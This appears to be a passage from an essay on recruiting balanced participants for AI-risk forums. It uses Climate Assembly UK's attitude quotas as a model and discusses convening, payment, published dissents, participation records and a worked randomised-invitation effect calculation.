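The organisers sent 30,000 letters, according to Climate Assembly UK, and 1,748 people replied that they were interested and free, a rate of 5.8%. A computer then picked 110 of them to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, and urban or rural residence. It also matched them on how concerned they were about climate change, using a national poll as the benchmark. Figures in Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* show how close the 108 people who attended came to an exact match with the poll:

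| Concern about climate change | Members in an exact match | Members who attended |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 56 | 53 |
| Fairly concerned | 36 | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 10 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The organisers included a few more people from the two least concerned groups than the poll implied, in case some dropped out or were absent. Even so, only three members were not concerned at all, when five would have matched the population. An AI forum with a single quota for "sceptics" could similarly fill its places with people who put the risk at 5% and find nobody who puts it near zero.

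*Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) recommended that citizens' assemblies in general recruit by attitude. Its observers noted loud, self-proclaimed climate sceptics among the members, some of whom tried to win others over, so the attitude quota did bring in real disagreement.

It did not balance party allegiance. About 18% of members felt close to the Green Party, which only 1.8% of eligible voters had voted for in 2019. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because many people who like a small party vote for a larger one. But the invitation letter had revealed the topic, and Elstub and colleagues thought this had attracted Green supporters. They advised organisers to ask about party allegiance and to tell invitees as little as possible about the subject. *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* (2024)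 found a similar imbalance in a local assembly in Herefordshire, which had significantly fewer Conservative voters than political balance would have required.

#### Why other quotas are not enough

Recruiting people from a mix of backgrounds may not produce a representative mix of beliefs. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and drew panels from it. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of climate concern no better than panels drawn purely at random, even when the researchers added a quota for political party. A quota for climate concern itself made the match substantially closer.

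AI forums often aim for a mix of professions. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* describes an invitation-only conference in Berkeley in October 2026 with a "curated mix" of people from AI laboratories, startups, think tanks, government, academia, civil society and the media. These people may well hold a wide range of views on catastrophic risk, but the organisers would have to ask them to be sure.

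#### An agenda that recruitment could not fix

The assembly's question took the net zero target as given. *Climate Assemblies*, published by Net Zero Watch, a campaign group that opposes net zero policy, objects that Parliament had chosen the target, not the public or the assembly. Members could say they thought the target was a mistake, but their task was to find ways of meeting it.

The objection does not undermine the recommendations, because the condition was explicit in the question, but it would be a strong reply to anyone who cited the assembly as proof that the public wanted the target. Similarly, even if an AI forum recruited a perfect balance of believers and doubters, asking them how to prevent a catastrophe would reveal very little about whether they expected one.

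#### What the starting attitudes made possible

The organisers had recorded members' concern at the outset, so researchers could later test whether it was related to changes in behaviour. Involve, the charity that ran the weekends, reports that 91% of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had changed their behaviour in at least one way. The number of changes was not significantly related to members' initial concern, but the test could have missed a real difference because so few members were unconcerned.

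Overall percentages can also hide a divide. In the final survey, 78% of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, and 6% disagreed. If all 108 members had answered, about six people would have disagreed. If all six were among the 19 least concerned members, that would be nearly a third of that group. An AI forum should therefore report satisfaction by camp as well as overall.

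#### What does not transfer to small expert fields

The assembly had about 16 volunteers for each place, so the computer had many people to select from. If a country had 200 sceptical AI experts and 5.8% of them volunteered, the organisers would have about 12 people and would probably have to take them all. They would also lack a reliable benchmark, since most experts ignore surveys and people disagree about who counts as an expert.

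Experts have more to lose by attending than the assembly's members did. The assembly let its members stay anonymous, whereas a well-known professor has a reputation and perhaps an employer to consider. She would also want to know the topic before agreeing to come. The assembly's organisers could replace an ordinary member who withdrew with someone similar from the reserve list, but a forum could not replace the head of Nvidia this way. The assembly also barred elected politicians and paid party staff. An AI forum that barred everyone with a professional stake in the answer would lose many of the people who know most about the subject.

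*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports anecdotes from practitioners that volunteers for citizens' assemblies sometimes misreport traits that organisers can't verify. AI experts' stated beliefs are easier to check, because many have published their views and an organiser can compare what they say now with what they wrote before the invitation.

### Making it worth opponents' while to attend

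A quota reserves seats for opponents but gives them no reason to fill them. Several other remedies could, though each has limits.

#### Shared convening

Opponents are more likely to trust an agenda they helped to write. The climate assembly's 19-member advisory panel included people from Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the National Farmers' Union, the Confederation of British Industry and the free-market Adam Smith Institute. Panel members commented on every part of the plans and suggested other speakers, and the organisers published the minutes. But four expert leads drafted the content, and Parliament had the final say.

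An AI forum could go further by letting each camp nominate two conveners and requiring all four to accept the wording of every question. They would probably not all accept "How should governments prevent a loss of control?", but they would be more likely to agree on "How likely is a loss of control, and what evidence would change your estimate?"

Camps have no membership lists, however, so nobody can say who speaks for accelerationists. An organiser could pick the friendliest opponents she knows, and a hostile convener could stall indefinitely. A deadline would limit the stalling. If the conveners still disagree by then, the forum could spend half its time on each side's preferred question.

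A host from outside the camps can also help. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* describes a Harvard event in November 2025 that brought together Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The centre cast them as an accelerationist, a sceptic and a "safetyist". Its "sceptics" worry about AI's effect on inequality, so they are closer to the ethics camp than to industry sceptics. The event shows that people from three camps will accept the same invitation, though an evening's conversation requires much less of them than negotiating a joint statement.

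#### Payment

The climate assembly paid members £150 a weekend, which nobody waived, and covered travel, accommodation and, where needed, childcare. Payment would help a four-person charity that can't spare the staff time, but it does little to reassure a critic who fears seeming to endorse the event. Money from a foundation allied with one camp may make that fear worse. In the Norwegian survey, higher payments brought in more people but made the respondents less typical. Organisers should therefore check whether payment changes the mix of beliefs as well as the number of participants.

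#### Structured disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include formal debates, adversarial workshops and joint red-teaming in critical bridging. In joint red-teaming, researchers from both fields would try to make an AI system fail. Debates, however, can reward the best performer over the person with the best evidence. More simply, the climate assembly told members whether each speaker was an "informant", who had to cover the range of views and evidence, or an "advocate", who could argue for one view. An AI forum could copy this with almost no effort, and it would make it harder to present a campaigner as a neutral expert.

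#### Published dissents

Participants risk less by attending if they know that the organisers will publish their objections. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop in July 2025 on using AI to automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported both what the participants agreed on and what they still disputed. They broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was possible and warranted preparation, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levelled off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI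 research works.

A CSET workshop that month also led to a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the contributors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Two others, including Arvind Narayanan, had argued that AI's effects would spread gradually, like those of electricity. Nicholas Carlini, who had talked to both sides at The Curve and elsewhere, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views.

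They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems act on human values, and that developers of the most advanced AI should face independent audits. But Narayanan and his co-author thought that other ways of controlling AI would help to manage its effects, while the *AI 2027* group expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, the rivals agreed on several secondary beliefs but still disagreed on a policy core belief. However, six people willing to write an essay together are unlikely to be typical of their camps.

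Published dissents can mislead too. A report may give one objector as much space as 30 supporters, which organisers could address by stating how many people from each camp support each dissent. They may also bury a serious objection in an appendix, which they could avoid by putting the main objection beside the main conclusion.

### A participation record

Readers can judge these remedies only if organisers publish who was asked and who came. A participation record is a count, by camp, of people approached, declining, attending, leaving and signing. Suppose the organisers of an invented forum approach 60 people who are worried about catastrophic risk and 60 who doubt it:

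| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 60 | 60 |
| Declined | 9 | 33 |
| Unable to come, or no reply | 6 | 15 |
| Attended | 45 | 12 |
| Left early | 2 | 4 |
| Signed the statement | 42 | 3 |

The organisers could truthfully announce that "57 experts from both sides" took part, but that would leave out that 75% of the concerned people they approached accepted, compared with 20% of the sceptics. They could also announce that 79% of participants signed, although 93% of the concerned participants did, compared with 25% of the sceptics. Only three of the 60 sceptics they approached attended and signed.

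The record also protects honest organisers. A critic who knew only that 12 sceptics took part could accuse the organisers of inviting hardly any. The record shows that they approached equal numbers, so people can ask instead why 33 sceptics said no.

An organiser could still inflate the acceptance rate by sounding people out informally and sending formal invitations only to those who seemed keen, so "approached" should include informal enquiries. She could also invite sceptics a week before the event and concerned people three months before, so the record should give the invitation dates for each camp. It should also have a separate column for people whose views she doesn't know, and explain how she sorted the rest.

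Privacy limits how much detail forums can report. If only one accelerationist declined, a published count might identify him. Organisers can merge very small groups, or let an independent auditor check the full list and publish only the totals.

### Randomised invitation

A participation record can't show how the forum affected anyone's beliefs. Comparing sceptics who attended with those who stayed away would reintroduce selection bias. Organisers can avoid this by choosing invitees by lottery.

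Suppose the organisers have a long list of suitable sceptics. They invite half of them at random, and ask everyone on the list to rate the risk from 0 to 100 before the forum and again some months later. Of those invited, 40% attend, and 5% of the rest also attend, perhaps by taking a colleague's place. The average rating rises by 2.8 points among everyone invited, including those who refused, and by 0.7 points among everyone not invited.

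The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so the invitation caused the difference of 2.1 points. But it changed the attendance of only 35% of people. Another 5% would attend with or without an invitation, and 60% would stay away regardless. The invitation makes no difference to what those people do, so they add the same amount to both averages and cancel out. The whole 2.1 points must come from the 35%:

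(2.8 − 0.7) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 2.1 / 0.35 = 6 points

The forum therefore raised ratings by an average of 6 points among people who attended because of the invitation. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, "local" because it applies only to those people.

The calculation assumes that an invitation affects beliefs only by getting people to attend. If the organisers enclosed a briefing that moved the 60% who refused by one point each, that shift would account for 0.6 of the 2.1 points. The effect of attending would then be 1.5 / 0.35, or about 4.3 points. Sending the same briefing to everyone on the list would solve this.

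It also assumes that the forum does not influence the uninvited people who stay away. In a small field, attendees will probably go back to work and argue with colleagues who were on the list. If those arguments reached only uninvited people and caused half of their 0.7-point rise, the true effect would be 2.45 / 0.35, or 7 points. Organisers could reduce the problem by drawing lots among workplaces instead of individuals.

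Two further assumptions are that not being invited never makes someone attend, and that everyone answers both questionnaires. The first seems safe. The second seems doubtful, because people who refused to attend have little reason to fill in a form for the organisers months later. Paying for the questionnaires separately might help.

The greatest practical difficulty is recruiting enough people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, a lottery with 60 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 10 points. If the measured effect were a rise of 6 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 16. Cutting the margin to 4 points would take about 400 people in each group, more than many camps could supply. Several forums could pool their results if they asked the same questions. Organisers who want to be sure a famous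 sceptic is included can invite her outside the lottery and leave her out of the calculation.

Even a large, well-run lottery would not show how the forum would have affected the 60% who refuse when invited. Without further assumptions, the effect on them can only be placed within Manski's very wide bounds. Better terms might persuade some of them to attend. Organisers could test this by randomising the terms as well, for example by offering half of the invitees a say in the agenda.
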